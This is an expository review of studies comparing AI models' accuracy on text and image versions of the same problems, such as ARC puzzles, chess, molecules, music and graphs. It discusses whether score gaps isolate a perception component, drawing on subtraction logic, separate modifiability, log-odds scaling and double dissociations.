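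If the model had either not known a puzzle's rule or applied it correctly every time, it would have solved all ten of that puzzle's grids or none. In 70% of the puzzles, it solved some but not all. A shortcut that works only on certain grids would produce this pattern, but so would carelessness. A solver that knew the rule and got each grid right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would solve all ten only 35% of the time. The all-ten score is therefore a strict test of reliability and doesn't measure how often the model found the rule.

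Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, gave models five new tests on the rule behind each of 400 ARC puzzles. A model had to write a program for the rule, judge whether five new pairs of grids followed it, invent a valid pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced the correct grid in the usual test for 63% to 89% of the puzzles, but passed all five new tests for only 21% to 58%. They often wrote a correct program for a rule but failed another test on it. Each test began in a fresh conversation, though, so a model had to find the rule again and may have settled on a different one.

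The researchers also measured how many of these failures came from using different tests. On 20 puzzles where GPT-5.4 had passed every test, it failed at least once 25.5% of the time when given each of the five tests once, and 20.2% of the time when given a single test five times. Using different tests revealed some extra failures, but repeating one test revealed most of the inconsistency.

A model can answer inconsistently and still have a fairly general internal representation. Mondorf and colleagues recorded Qwen3.5-27B's internal state after it had read a puzzle's three examples. They then measured how often this state was closer to the state for another puzzle with the same operation, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects, than to the state for a puzzle with a different operation. The figure peaked at 73.4%, compared with 50% by chance, and was still 71.6% when they compared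 only puzzles that looked similar. Grouping the puzzles by ConceptARC's own concepts gave 64.5%. The model seems to represent "remove an object" in a similar way across very different puzzles, including many that it doesn't solve reliably.

Mondorf and colleagues caution that they haven't shown that the model uses this information when it answers. They suggest pushing its internal state towards the states typical of one operation to see whether it then performs that operation. They gave their models only text, so the experiment also doesn't show whether a picture of the same puzzle would produce a similar state.

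## Whether text and image versions pose the same task

The four views disagree about what a format gap means, but they all treat the text and image versions of a puzzle as the same problem. *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (Larkin and Simon, 1987) distinguishes two ways that representations can be equivalent. They are informationally equivalent if a solver could infer everything in each from the other. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, whatever is quick and easy to infer from one is also quick and easy to infer from the other.

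Here is a small graph (a set of points joined by lines), shown as a matrix and as a drawing. A 1 in the matrix means that two points are joined.

```
    A B C D E F
A   0 0 1 0 1 0
B   0 0 0 1 0 1            A           B
C   1 0 0 0 1 0           / \         / \
D   0 1 0 0 0 1          C---E       D---F
E   1 0 1 0 0 0
F   0 1 0 1 0 0
```

Anyone could reconstruct either version from the other, but which one is easier to use depends on the question. If we want to know whether a path leads from A to F, we can see at once in the drawing that they belong to separate triangles. With the matrix, we have to read row A, which leads to C and E, and then check their rows, which lead only back to the same three points. For other questions, the matrix is easier. If the graph had thirty points and a hundred crossing lines, finding out whether a line joins D and F would mean following lines through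 many crossings in the drawing, but checking only one entry in the matrix.

Simon made the point earlier, in *On the Forms of Mental Representation*, with a rectangle twice as long as it is high. One line divides it into two squares and another joins opposite corners. To find out whether the lines cross, we could prove a theorem, solve a pair of equations, or draw the rectangle and look. All three methods use the same information, but most people find drawing by far the easiest.

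Larkin and Simon trace such differences mainly to search (finding the relevant items) and recognition (matching them to something the solver knows). A diagram reduces search by putting related items next to each other. Recognition depends on what the solver has learned. Serbian and Croatian are nearly the same language, but according to Larkin and Simon, Serbs and Croats struggle to read each other's newspapers because one uses the Cyrillic alphabet and the other the Roman. A chess expert sees an open file (a clear column of squares) where a beginner sees separate empty squares. A format's difficulty therefore depends partly on the solver, which is why people can find coloured grids easier than integers while o3 finds the grids harder.

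An evaluator can check that the text and image versions contain the same information by converting each into the other. However, subtracting one score from the other to isolate a skill also requires pure insertion, meaning that one version adds that skill without changing how the rest of the task is done. The conversion check doesn't establish this.

Text and image versions of a task can easily differ slightly in the information they give. A line of chess notation records whether a player may still castle, which a picture of the board can't always show. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) describes a test in which a model must find the maximum flow between two points in a graph, given as a drawing or a matrix. The drawing marks the two points by colour, but the matrix has no colours, so the instructions have to name them. The kind of text can also affect the comparison. Another task presents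 a mathematical function as a plot or in writing. The researchers avoided writing it as computer code because a model might do better with code than with ordinary text, and they could then have mistaken that advantage for an advantage of text over images.

### Four fields with two notations each

*SEAM* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark covering four fields in which experts already use both a written and a visual notation. Chess has the line of characters described earlier and the board. Chemistry has SMILES, which encodes a molecule's atoms and bonds as a string, and structural diagrams. Music has ABC notation, which writes notes as letters, and sheet music. Graphs have matrices and drawings. Each field has four tasks of 200 multiple-choice questions each, 3,200 in all, and either version alone contains enough information to answer a question. Tang and colleagues used separate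 notations rather than pictures of text because they think pictures of text mainly test whether a model can recognise characters.

They gave the questions to 21 models. GPT-5 answered 80.4% correctly from text and 63.2% from images. Three small open models did slightly better from images, but scored only 33% to 35%, when guessing would give 25%. The results varied a great deal by field:

| Field | GPT-5, text | GPT-5, image | Claude 4.1 Opus, text | Claude 4.1 Opus, image | Qwen2.5-VL-72B, text | Qwen2.5-VL-72B, image |
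|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 71.0% | 74.6% | 80.6% | 71.8% | 54.2% | 58.6% |
| Chemistry | 91.0% | 75.8% | 94.5% | 85.1% | 57.5% | 55.9% |
| Music | 80.6% | 34.3% | 58.1% | 34.8% | 42.5% | 34.1% |
| Graphs | 79.1% | 68.4% | 97.4% | 39.4% | 64.7% | 41.4% |

GPT-5's overall gap of 17 points is an average of a 46-point loss on sheet music, smaller losses on molecules and graphs, and a small gain on chess. More than half of the models did better at chess from an image of the board. Tang and colleagues say that models often did as well or better from images in chemistry too, but only two of the 21 did better there. A single figure for how much a model loses when given images would depend mostly on which fields the evaluator included.

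GPT-5 gave the same answer to both versions of a question 62.7% of the time. To judge this figure, we need to know how often the answers would match by luck. If a model has accuracy p in both formats and its answers are independent, both are right with probability p², and both land on the same one of the three wrong options with probability (1 − p)²/3. Tang and colleagues use the sum as their baseline. With GPT-5's two different accuracies, it becomes

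0.804 × 0.632 + (0.196 × 0.368)/3 ≈ 0.53.

GPT-5's agreement between formats can be at most about 83%, because its accuracy is 17.2 percentage points higher with text, so it must give different answers to at least that share of questions. Its actual agreement is about a third of the way from the level expected by chance (53%) to that maximum. Some of that third may only reflect that hard questions are hard in both formats. However, Beger and colleagues found that models often state a different rule when given the same version twice, so even a model unaffected by format might fall short of 83%.

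### Text has reading problems too

Zhang and colleagues' maze results showed that models can mishandle text as well as images. Tang and colleagues found that tokens often don't match the units of the notation, which may be one cause. In SMILES, parentheses mark branches in a molecule and square brackets can mark charged atoms, but the models' software cut the strings into pieces such as "OC", "cc" and "([". In chess notation, it often merged two neighbouring pawns, PP, into one token. The ABC notation used for music and the matrices used for graphs contain more punctuation and split more cleanly. This fits the overall scores, in which text had its largest leads over images in music and graphs and did worst relative to images in chess.

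When Tang and colleagues split the chess notation into one token per piece, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 54.0%, compared with 54.2% with the original tokens. They suggest that the better split helped but its unfamiliarity hurt, because the model had learned from text in which PP was a single token. The original tokens may also have done little harm in the first place.

GPT-5's results on graphs are better evidence that a text score can understate an ability. It solved 79.1% of the graph problems from the matrix and 68.4% from the drawing, but 99.9% when it had both. The matrix contains everything needed to solve the problems, and Claude 4.1 Opus solved 97.4% from it alone. So GPT-5 evidently could reason about these graphs, but having only the matrix sometimes kept it from doing so. Most other models gained little or nothing from having both versions.

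Dividing images into patches causes similar trouble. Models made serious errors about two lines of a graph when a patch boundary fell near the point where the lines crossed.

### Reading a problem without working through it

A picture of text seems to avoid most of these complications, since the wording is identical and the model only has to read it. Sun and colleagues tested this with five input modes. Besides plain text and a picture of everything, they tried a picture with the instructions as text. In the remaining two modes, the model had to transcribe the picture before solving the problem, either in a single reply or in two separate steps, where the second step contained only its transcription. These are results for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems:

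| Input | InternVL3-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 78.0% | 93.6% | 95.8% |
| Picture of everything | 42.5% | 30.7% | 96.5% |
| Picture, with instructions as text | 49.5% | 39.6% | 85.1% |
| Transcribe and solve in one reply | 0.0% | 18.0% | 77.9% |
| Transcribe, then solve separately | 87.9% | 94.8% | 68.2% |

The two smaller models did very well when they worked from their own transcriptions, so they must have been able to read the pictures. Wang and colleagues used similar logic in their two-stage puzzle experiments, but there the description also had to pick out objects.

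InternVL3-8B scored almost ten points higher from its transcription than from the original text. A transcription can't contain more information than the original, so the second step must have helped in some other way, perhaps through the wording of the prompt. The gap was larger for Pixtral-12B, which scored 3.8% from the original text and 55.1% from its transcription. Since it can solve about half of these problems, the 3.8% clearly didn't reflect its arithmetic ability, and we would learn little about vision from a comparison with that score.

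Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to the missing step-by-step working mentioned earlier. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, wrote an average of 618 characters for text and only 32 for pictures. The researchers also classified 4,195 wrong answers. Calculation mistakes made up 16.7% of the errors on pictures and 11.1% of those on text, while the shares of factual and reasoning errors barely changed. They conclude that pictures don't impair a model's knowledge or logic. This doesn't quite follow, because the models made more errors on pictures, so similar shares mean more factual and reasoning errors.

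Their training experiment is more convincing. They collected correct solutions that Qwen3-VL-8B had written for arithmetic problems in text, paired them with pictures of the same problems, and trained the model to produce those solutions from the pictures. The training changed the language model but not the vision encoder. Accuracy on pictures rose from 30.7% to 92.7%, close to the model's 94.1% on text after training. After the same training on arithmetic alone, InternVL3-8B also improved on pictures of general-knowledge questions, from 33.9% to 68.0%.

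However, when the researchers trained only the vision encoder, accuracy on pictures still rose to 85.3%. Changing either the encoder or the language model removed most of the gap, so we can't tell from the improvement which one was at fault. The language model may have learned to reason from the visual tokens it received, or the encoder may have learned to produce tokens that triggered the reasoning the language model already did for text.

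The gap also depended on the source of the images. GPT-5.2 answered 51.9% of questions about scientific articles correctly from extracted text and 77.3% from images of the pages. It did better from text on questions about Wikipedia articles, scoring 97.5% from text and 71.7% from screenshots. Accuracy was lower when Sun and colleagues turned the same material into plain artificial images than when they used the real pages. They suggest that models have seen many real documents in training, so an evaluator who uses black text on a white background may be testing them on an unfamiliar kind of image.

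### A disagreement about fonts

van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *Same Content, Different Answers*, asked 15 models the same questions as text, as images and as a mixture of both. They first had each model transcribe the image, and their main results include only questions that it had read perfectly. Even so, the share of questions to which a model gave the same answer in all three formats ranged from 6.6% to 90.7%. GPT-5-mini was the most consistent. Of the questions it could solve in at least one format, it still failed 8.7% in another.

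In a second test, van Sprang and colleagues varied the look of the text. Changing the font, even to a cursive one, changed most models' accuracy by no more than two points, whereas Sun and colleagues had found changes of up to 47 points. Sun and colleagues suggest that the results differ because they measured accuracy and van Sprang's team measured consistency. That can't be the whole explanation, since van Sprang's team also compared accuracy across fonts.

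The studies' methods offer better explanations for their different results. Van Sprang and colleagues counted only questions that a model had transcribed perfectly, which removed most of the effect a hard-to-read font could have. They also checked that people could read every font, kept the questions short, and told the models to reason step by step in every format. Sun and colleagues found the largest losses with an elaborate handwriting font. Both results can be right if a font matters a great deal when it causes misreading and very little otherwise. Colour did matter among correctly read questions. Most models did better with red or yellow text than with black, which one wouldn't predict from how people read.

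To rule out the possibility that models had memorised the text versions of familiar questions, van Sprang and colleagues wrote new systems of equations using only digits and the letters A to E. Nearly all the models transcribed these perfectly. The researchers conclude that models are inherently better with text, but six of the 15 solved more of these equations from images than from text. InternVL3-2B solved 14.0% from text and 33.3% from images, while Qwen2.5-VL-32B solved 87.2% from text and 75.2% from images. These results confirm that the format affects the answer, but they only weakly support the conclusion that text is generally better.

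### Why some researchers blame perception and others reasoning

Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Enough*, split the format gap into two parts. They compared accuracy on the original text, on the model's own transcription of a picture, and on the picture itself:

text − picture = (text − transcription) + (transcription − picture).

On a set of 500 mathematics problems, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 75.5% from text, 76.4% from its own transcriptions of the pictures, and 70.9% from the pictures themselves. The text score minus the transcription score is what the model loses by misreading, here −0.9 points. The transcription score minus the picture score is what it loses even though it can read the problem, here 5.5 points. Misreading therefore explains none of the gap between text and pictures.

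Lau and colleagues add that 92% of the model's wrong answers to pictures came on problems it had read correctly. This figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the model read 97% of all the problems correctly and would have got about a quarter of them wrong from text anyway. Misreading made errors more likely but was too rare to account for many of them. The model was wrong on 11 of the 16 problems it misread, compared with 133 of the 484 it read correctly.

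Newer models still show this kind of gap, particularly on hard questions. On graduate-level science questions, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 82.0% with text and 77.8% with pictures of the text, while Qwen3.6-27B scored 73.9% and 65.6%.

The gap for a single model can depend heavily on how the evaluator sets up the test. Qwen3-VL-8B lost 63 points on Sun and colleagues' school arithmetic but under 5 on Lau and colleagues' much harder problems. Lau and colleagues told the model to reason in every format, which probably prevented the very short answers that Sun and colleagues observed. They also checked answer length and ruled it out as the cause of the remaining gap. So a lack of written working may explain most of the large gap in the first experiment and none of the small gap in the second.

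Transcribing first helped a lot in Sun and colleagues' two-step test, but in van Sprang and colleagues' experiments it changed accuracy by between −13 and +10 points. The instruction to reason may also explain this difference, since van Sprang and colleagues' models were already reasoning step by step from the image and so had less to gain.

Besides reading words, a model given sheet music or a drawing of a graph has to work out where a note sits on the staff or which points a line joins. Tang and colleagues told their models to reason step by step, so a failure to write out any working is unlikely to explain the gaps they found. Perception is a more plausible explanation, as it was in the maze experiments by Zhang and colleagues, where practice at locating cells improved performance.

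*TokenSwap*, the test that replaces words in a question with pictures, supports this division. The gap became much smaller when the researchers used pictures of the written words instead of pictures of the things themselves. Most of the loss therefore came from recognising what an image showed, rather than from receiving information as an image. Step-by-step prompting didn't reliably help. It widened the gap by about three points for one version of Qwen3-VL and narrowed it by a similar amount for another. But models trained to reason at length had an average gap of 10.1 points, compared with 25.5 for the others.

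If all these tests measured one underlying weakness, a model with a large gap on one should also have a large gap on another. Among the eight models tested on both *TokenSwap* and SEAM, accuracy with images was strongly correlated across the two tests (r = 0.91), but the size of the gap was not (r = −0.03). Eight models are too few to settle whether the tests measure the same weakness, and a difference between two scores is noisier than either score.

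### What happens inside the model

Accuracy can't show whether a model solves the two versions in the same way, so some researchers have looked for the components it uses. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) studied three vision-language models on five simple tasks, such as counting the bananas in a picture or in a list of words. For each task and format, they looked for a circuit, a small set of components that accounts for most of the model's performance. They estimated how much the answer would shift if they replaced a component's activity with its activity on a prompt that has a different answer. They then added components to the circuit, starting with those that had the largest estimated effect, until the circuit alone reproduced over 80% of the model's performance.

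On average, the text and image circuits for a task shared only 18% of their components. The overlap was close to zero in the part that handles the data (the list or the picture), 12% in the part that handles the question, and 38% in the part that produces the answer. The low overlap for the question is surprising because its wording is nearly the same in both formats.

Different components can do the same job, so Nikankin and colleagues swapped parts of the circuits between formats. Swapping the parts that handle the question or produce the answer made little difference, but swapping the parts that handle the data reduced performance to the level they got with randomly chosen components. The models therefore seem to process a list and a picture differently, then use different but interchangeable components to do similar things with the results.

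They also found that a picture's tokens grow more similar to the matching text tokens in later layers. By then, the model has already passed much of the picture's information on to the question, so the increased similarity may come too late to help. To test this, they ran the model once, recorded the visual tokens from a later layer, and ran it again with those tokens inserted into an earlier layer. Accuracy on images rose by 4.6 points on average, closing about 32% of the gap to text. They tried many pairs of layers and reported the best, which inflates the result. But the same procedure usually helped less with text, so neither luck nor the extra computation is likely to explain all of the gain.

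The gain was smallest, at 0.3 to 2.4 points, in a task that required a fact about a person or landmark. The text version gave the name, while the picture showed only a face or a building, so the model had to supply the name itself. The two versions therefore don't contain the same information, and moving tokens between layers can't do much for a model that doesn't recognise the person or landmark.

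Other work disagrees about how late models combine the two formats. In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) argue for late integration, based on experiments mainly on PaliGemma-3B, a small model with 18 layers. Copying visual tokens from early layers into the last few hardly changed the model's predictions, but copying text tokens changed them completely. They infer that the model keeps refining text while leaving visual information almost untouched. The comparison is unfair, however, because the text tokens included the position from which the model produces its answer, and overwriting that position would spoil the output regardless of how the model treated images. Copying the visual tokens may also have had little effect because the last layers made little further use of them.

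*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) argues that the similarity begins much earlier. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) reports that vision-language models and text-only mathematics models activate many of the same neurons on reasoning tasks. This is compatible with the small overlap that Nikankin and colleagues found, because a neuron can be active in both cases without being among the most important for either.

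Lau and colleagues tested more directly whether the form of the visual information limits reasoning. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B on pictures of problems it had solved as text but failed as pictures. Its accuracy on pictures of new problems rose from 70.9% to 82.4%, above its original text score of 75.5%. Much of this gain came from practice at mathematics, since training on the same problems as text raised the picture score to 79.3%.

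They then inserted the visual representations from the model trained on pictures into the original model. The original model's accuracy rose to 75.2%, almost the same as its score from text. It could already transcribe nearly all of these pictures, so it had the information it needed, and the new representations seem to have made that information easier to use. But the training had changed the whole model, so the inserted representations could also have contained some results of the problem-solving.

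## Whether a score gap measures a separate component

The practice of measuring a mental step by subtracting one result from another goes back to the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders, who published the method in 1868. Donders compared reaction times on tasks that seemed to differ by a single step. In one task, a person might press a key with the right hand for one signal and do nothing for another. In the other task, the person would respond to each signal with a different hand. If the average times were 300 and 350 milliseconds, Donders would have estimated that choosing a hand takes 50 milliseconds.

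Sternberg (2001), in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, sets out the assumptions behind this calculation. The longer task must consist of the shorter one plus one more step, the shared steps must take the same time in both tasks (pure insertion), and each task's total time must be the sum of its step times. Subtraction produces a number whether or not these assumptions hold, so getting a number is not evidence that they do.

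Researchers can test the assumptions if they have two steps, B and C, that they can add to a basic task separately or together. If T is the average time, the prediction is

T(with B and C) − T(with C) = T(with B) − T(basic task).

In other words, adding B should take the same extra time whether or not C is there.

Sternberg warns against a check that looks similar but tests nothing. In a series of increasingly complex tasks, the differences between successive tasks always add up, by arithmetic, to the difference between the first and the last. Attempts to divide a format gap into parts face the same problem. In *TokenSwap*, GPT-5.1 lost 0.4 points when pictures of the written words replaced some of the words in a question, and another 7.3 when the pictures showed the things themselves. These losses would add up to the full 7.7-point gap however the model processed the pictures. The same is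 true of Lau and colleagues' division of the gap into misreading and everything else. Such figures show where accuracy falls, but not that two separate components are responsible.

Brain researchers adopted subtraction too, comparing scans instead of times. *The trouble with cognitive subtraction* (1996) argues that pure insertion is not valid for the brain. Its example is naming an object, which involves recognising the object and retrieving its name. Retrieving a name did not by itself activate a region in the lower temporal lobe, but it strongly changed how that region responded when people recognised an object. The effect of adding a step therefore depended on what else the brain was doing. The models in Sun and colleagues' study violated pure insertion in a similar way when they skipped written working on problems shown as pictures.

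### Varying format and difficulty together

Sternberg proposes a different test, called separate modifiability. Two parts of a process count as separate if a researcher can change each without changing the other. To show this, they need one factor that affects only part A and another that affects only part B. An accuracy score reflects both parts, so the researcher also needs a rule for how they combine, and must test every level of one factor with every level of the other (a factorial design).

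*Separate Modifiability and the Search for Processing Modules* (Sternberg, 2003) describes an experiment in which nine people judged whether numbers, shown as digits or as French words, were larger or smaller than 65. The numbers also varied in how close they were to 65. People took 204 milliseconds longer with words than with digits, and 159 milliseconds longer with the closest numbers than with the furthest. The effect of closeness differed between the formats by only 4 milliseconds, with a standard error of 20. This is what we would expect if people first read the number and then compared it with 65, and the format affected only the reading.

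The result isn't conclusive, because the data are also compatible with a true difference of 40 milliseconds. *Modular processes in mind and brain* (2011) calls it a common error to deny that an interaction exists merely because it isn't statistically significant. Still, the experiment shows that changing the format can sometimes leave the rest of a task unaffected. This seems to hold even though words raised activity in some brain regions and lowered it in others, which suggests that people read the two formats by different processes.

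An evaluator could run the same kind of experiment on an AI model by giving it easy and hard problems in both formats. Suppose these are the first three scores:

| | Text | Image |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Hard problems | 0.60 | ? |

If handling the format and solving the problem are independent steps, their probabilities of success multiply. On easy problems, switching to images lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.60, which is two-thirds of the original. The same factor should lower the score on hard problems from 0.60 to 0.40. The gap would shrink from 30 points to 20 even though images were no easier to read.

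A score of 0.15 would mean that format and difficulty interact, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of one removable step. Perhaps the model reasons less when given an image, which matters more on hard problems. But the evaluator may also have chosen a poor measure of difficulty, such as grid size, which affects reading as well as solving. The prediction would then fail even for a model with two separate steps. A score near 0.40 would be more informative, because it would support both the multiplication rule and the claim that the steps are separate.

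Training can also show whether a part is separately modifiable. *TokenSwap* reports training InternVL3-8B on requests in which pictures replaced some of the words. The model's score on questions with pictures rose from 43.8% to 51.8%, while its score on text barely changed (74.1% to 74.8%). Training on the same requests as plain text didn't raise the picture score. The model's handling of pictures could therefore improve without much effect on its handling of text. Completing Sternberg's test would also require a change that improves only the reasoning, which should raise both scores by the same proportion.

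### Points, proportions and odds

Whether two gaps are equal depends on the scale. A fall from 95% to 85% is 10 points, and a fall from 50% to 30% is 20, so the second looks larger. But in the first case the errors triple, from 5% to 15%, while in the second they rise by less than half. Statisticians often use log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

ln(0.95/0.05) − ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.21

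ln(0.50/0.50) − ln(0.30/0.70) = 0.85

On this scale, the fall from 95% to 85% is the larger one.

This affects real comparisons, such as the smaller gaps that *TokenSwap* reports for models trained to reason at length. Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 78.2% on text to 57.1% with pictures, and the version trained to reason fell from 92.8% to 80.8%. The reasoning version lost far fewer points (12.0 against 21.1) but slightly more in log-odds (1.12 against 0.99). It clearly did better with pictures, but whether pictures hurt it less depends on the scale. Some differences are large enough to hold on both scales. LLaVA-OV-72B fell from 90.9% to 45.1%, a larger drop than either Qwen model's in both points (45.8) and log-odds (2.50).

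In the example with easy and hard problems, each scale gives a different prediction for the missing score:

| If switching to images always... | Predicted score on hard image problems |
|---|---|
| multiplies the score by the same fraction | 0.40 |
| subtracts the same number of points | 0.30 |
| lowers the log-odds by the same amount | 0.20 |

If the model scored 0.20, difficulty would lower its score by 30 points on text and 40 on images. This apparent interaction disappears when the scores are converted to log-odds. The psychologist Geoffrey Loftus warned in 1978 that many interactions in memory experiments could disappear in the same way. With 100 problems in each cell, a score of 0.15 would be well below 0.40, but chance could easily explain its difference from 0.20.

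The evaluator can't simply choose the scale on which the interaction disappears. Sternberg argues that simple results on a transformed scale are evidence for separate parts only if a plausible mechanism would produce them. Multiplicative effects have such a mechanism, since a model that must both read and solve a problem fails if either step fails. In the detection of faint visual patterns, Sternberg finds that effects that add in log-odds are easy to explain if both factors act on one process, but hard to explain with two separate processes.

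An interaction is more robust to rescaling when it reverses which format scores higher. If scores are higher with text under one condition and higher with images under another, any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores will also preserve the reversal.

Scores near the top or bottom of a scale cause further problems. A score of 100% on text doesn't reveal how much spare capacity a model has, and if a model is guessing in both formats, the change of format can't lower its accuracy. Guessing also changes the multiplication rule, because some answers are right by luck. If the problems in the example had four answer options, the predicted score would be 0.44 instead of 0.40.

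### A gap that changes with the task

*TwinICL* (Xue, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides data on how much a score gap can vary when the content stays the same. The model sees sequences of simple shapes, either as names or as a picture. It gets up to 16 examples with answers, infers the rule and applies it to a new sequence. If the rule is to name the second shape, the answer to "pentagon, heart, square, triangle, circle" is "heart". The answers are always in text.

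With 16 examples, six open models scored an average of 20 points lower from pictures. These are the averages for the four families of tasks:

| Family | Example of a rule | Text | Image | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Name the second shape | 75.6% | 43.9% | 31.7 |
| Transformation | Reverse the sequence | 36.8% | 12.1% | 24.7 |
| Aggregation | Count the shapes | 82.8% | 66.8% | 16.0 |
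| Relation | Say whether two shapes match | 63.1% | 61.0% | 2.1 |

The small gap on relation tasks doesn't mean the models saw those pictures well. In six of the ten tasks, the rule compared two neighbouring shapes in a sequence of seven, and the models scored close to 50% in both formats, about what guessing would give. When the sequence contained only the two shapes to compare, they scored 98.9% from text and 90.2% from pictures. Reversing three shapes in the middle of a sequence also produced almost no gap, because the models nearly always failed in both formats.

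The number of examples also changed the gap, but the direction depended on the model. Going from 2 examples to 16 narrowed the gap from about 26 points to 12 for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and widened it from 11 to 29 for Gemma 4-31B.

Xue and colleagues also ran a factorial experiment on five tasks, in which they either stated the rule or left the model to infer it from the same 16 examples. If handling pictures and inferring the rule were separate steps, the first three scores for each task should predict the fourth by multiplication. These are the results for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B without extended reasoning, with the predictions added:

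| Task | Rule stated, text | Rule stated, image | Rule hidden, text | Rule hidden, image: predicted | Rule hidden, image: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the most frequent shape | 97% | 69% | 96% | 68% | 17% |
| Merge neighbouring duplicates | 92% | 41% | 54% | 24% | 46% |
| Reverse the sequence | 100% | 93% | 95% | 88% | 93% |
| Move the first two shapes to the end | 100% | 57% | 28% | 16% | 4% |
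| Name the second shape | 100% | 92% | 51% | 47% | 31% |

Some predictions were too high and others too low. When the task was to find the most frequent shape, hiding the rule barely changed the text score but reduced the image score from 69% to 17%. When the task was to merge duplicates, hiding the rule lowered the text score by 38 points but didn't lower the image score. GPT-5.4 came closer to the predictions on average (59% against 62%), but its average also combined errors in both directions.

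One likely reason is that a model given the rule needs to read only the last picture, while one that has to infer the rule must read several pictures well enough to compare them with their answers. Stating or hiding the rule therefore changes how much the model must read from the pictures as well as how much it must reason. The same is probably true of ARC puzzles, where a solver must read the example grids to find the rule.

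The gap also depended on what other help the model got. On the five tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 8.4 points higher from text under the standard conditions. With extended reasoning, it scored 27.8 points lower from text, because its image score rose to 98.6% while its text score hardly changed. When the researchers also told it to learn the task from the examples and reply with only the answer, it scored 100% from text and 99% from images. Any extra words in a reply counted as an error, so some of its earlier failures on text may have been due to how it phrased the answer. Because text scored higher under the standard conditions and images scored higher with extended reasoning, using a different scale couldn't remove the interaction between format and reasoning.

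Adding an accurate caption to every picture raised Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's image score by 24 points under the standard conditions and by 54 with extended reasoning. These two experiments would give very different estimates of how many points the model lost through poor perception. Xue and colleagues conclude that the gap is "not … a direct measure of any single capability".

### Adding pictures to a question

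*TokenSwap* seems to offer a way to increase the visual demand in steps, since its gap grew from 13.5 points with one picture to around 20 with more. The nine models behind these figures averaged 84% on text, so a loss of 13.5 points means that one picture made them miss about 16% of the questions they would otherwise have got right. If each further picture independently had the same effect, the gap would be about 25 points with two pictures and 49 with five, rather than the observed 20 or so.

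The actual gap grew much more slowly. The rest of a question may help a model work out what a picture shows, and some pictures may not matter to the answer. However, the comparison is between different questions, and those with five replaceable words may differ in subject or difficulty from those with one. Replacing one, two and then three words in the same question would show more clearly how the losses combine.

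### Using different formats for different steps

A single gap can also combine a gain and a loss. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* divides ARC puzzles into finding the rule and applying it. A model first wrote down a rule after seeing the examples as text or as images, then applied a written rule to the test grid in one of the two formats:

| Format for finding the rule | Format for applying it | GPT-4o | o4-mini |
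|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Text | 10.5% | 42.5% |
| Images | Text | 13.5% | 45.5% |
| Images | Images | 6.25% | 25.0% |
| Text | Images | not tested | not tested |

Using images instead of text to find the rule raised both models' scores by three points, but then also using images to apply it lowered o4-mini's score by 20.5 points. The researchers conclude that images are better for seeing overall patterns and text is better for changing exact cells. An evaluator who compared only the all-text and all-image conditions would have seen o4-mini lose 17.5 points and missed the gain. The three-point gain is small, but a third model, Gemini 2.5, showed a similar one.

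Without the missing condition, we can't tell whether the two effects are separate. If they were separate and the probabilities multiplied, o4-mini should solve about 23% of the puzzles when it finds the rule from text and applies it to images. It might do worse if the rules it wrote from text referred to row and column numbers, which are hard to follow in a picture.

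## What single and double dissociations can show

Neuropsychologists learn about the mind by looking at which abilities a brain injury has impaired and which it has spared. They rely on injuries because they can't add a step to a patient's thinking, as Donders tried to do with tasks. A patient who does well on one task and badly on another shows a single dissociation.

*Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) recounts how the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber explained in 1955 why a single dissociation is weak evidence for separate systems. Damage to the temporal lobes on both sides of the brain makes it hard to tell things apart by sight. Even if a patient with this damage can still tell things apart by touch, the temporal lobes may serve both senses, and vision may simply be easier to disrupt. Karl Lashley had described a similar case in rats. Destroying more than 15% of the cortex, in any part,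 seriously disturbed a rat's ability to run a complex maze, while destroying as much as half didn't affect its ability to run a simpler one. This is probably because the complex maze is harder, not because rats have a separate system for each maze.

Teuber's solution was to look for a second patient, with damage elsewhere, who could tell things apart by sight but not by touch. If vision were merely more fragile than touch, damage that impaired touch should impair vision at least as much. The two patients together show a double dissociation.

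Two memory patients show how much a second case can add. In the 1960s, most psychologists believed that information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. A patient known as HM could repeat six digits but couldn't form new long-term memories. This fitted the theory, because long-term memory might need everything short-term memory needs and more. Another patient, KF, could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. When the psychologist Tim Shallice first heard about KF, he replied that such a case was theoretically impossible. KF's case led researchers towards theories in which information can reach long-term memory by another route.

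### Models in place of patients

In a comparison of formats, AI models take the place of patients, and the text and image versions of a problem take the place of the two tasks. The gap between o3's text and image scores on ConceptARC is a single dissociation, so Teuber's objection applies. The image version may just be harder for o3. Testing more models doesn't answer the objection if they all do worse with images, because a harder image version would also explain that result.

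*A failure of Imagination* (2026), however, describes a shape-counting task on which models such as Qwen2.5-VL did much better from a picture than from an equivalent text description. Larger Qwen2.5-VL models lose accuracy on pictures of graphs, so neither format is harder in general. But counting shapes and reading graphs are different problems, and a picture may make shapes easy to count and crossing lines hard to follow. To answer Teuber's objection, an evaluator needs two models that show opposite patterns on the same problems.

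Even then, the analogy with patients is imperfect. Neuropsychologists assume that all healthy people's minds have the same basic structure, which lets them combine evidence from HM and KF into one theory of memory. AI models don't share a structure in this way. Some have a separate vision encoder and some don't, and their developers train them on different data. If one model does better with text and another with images, the two may solve the problems in different ways. The result would then show how the models differ, but not necessarily how either works.

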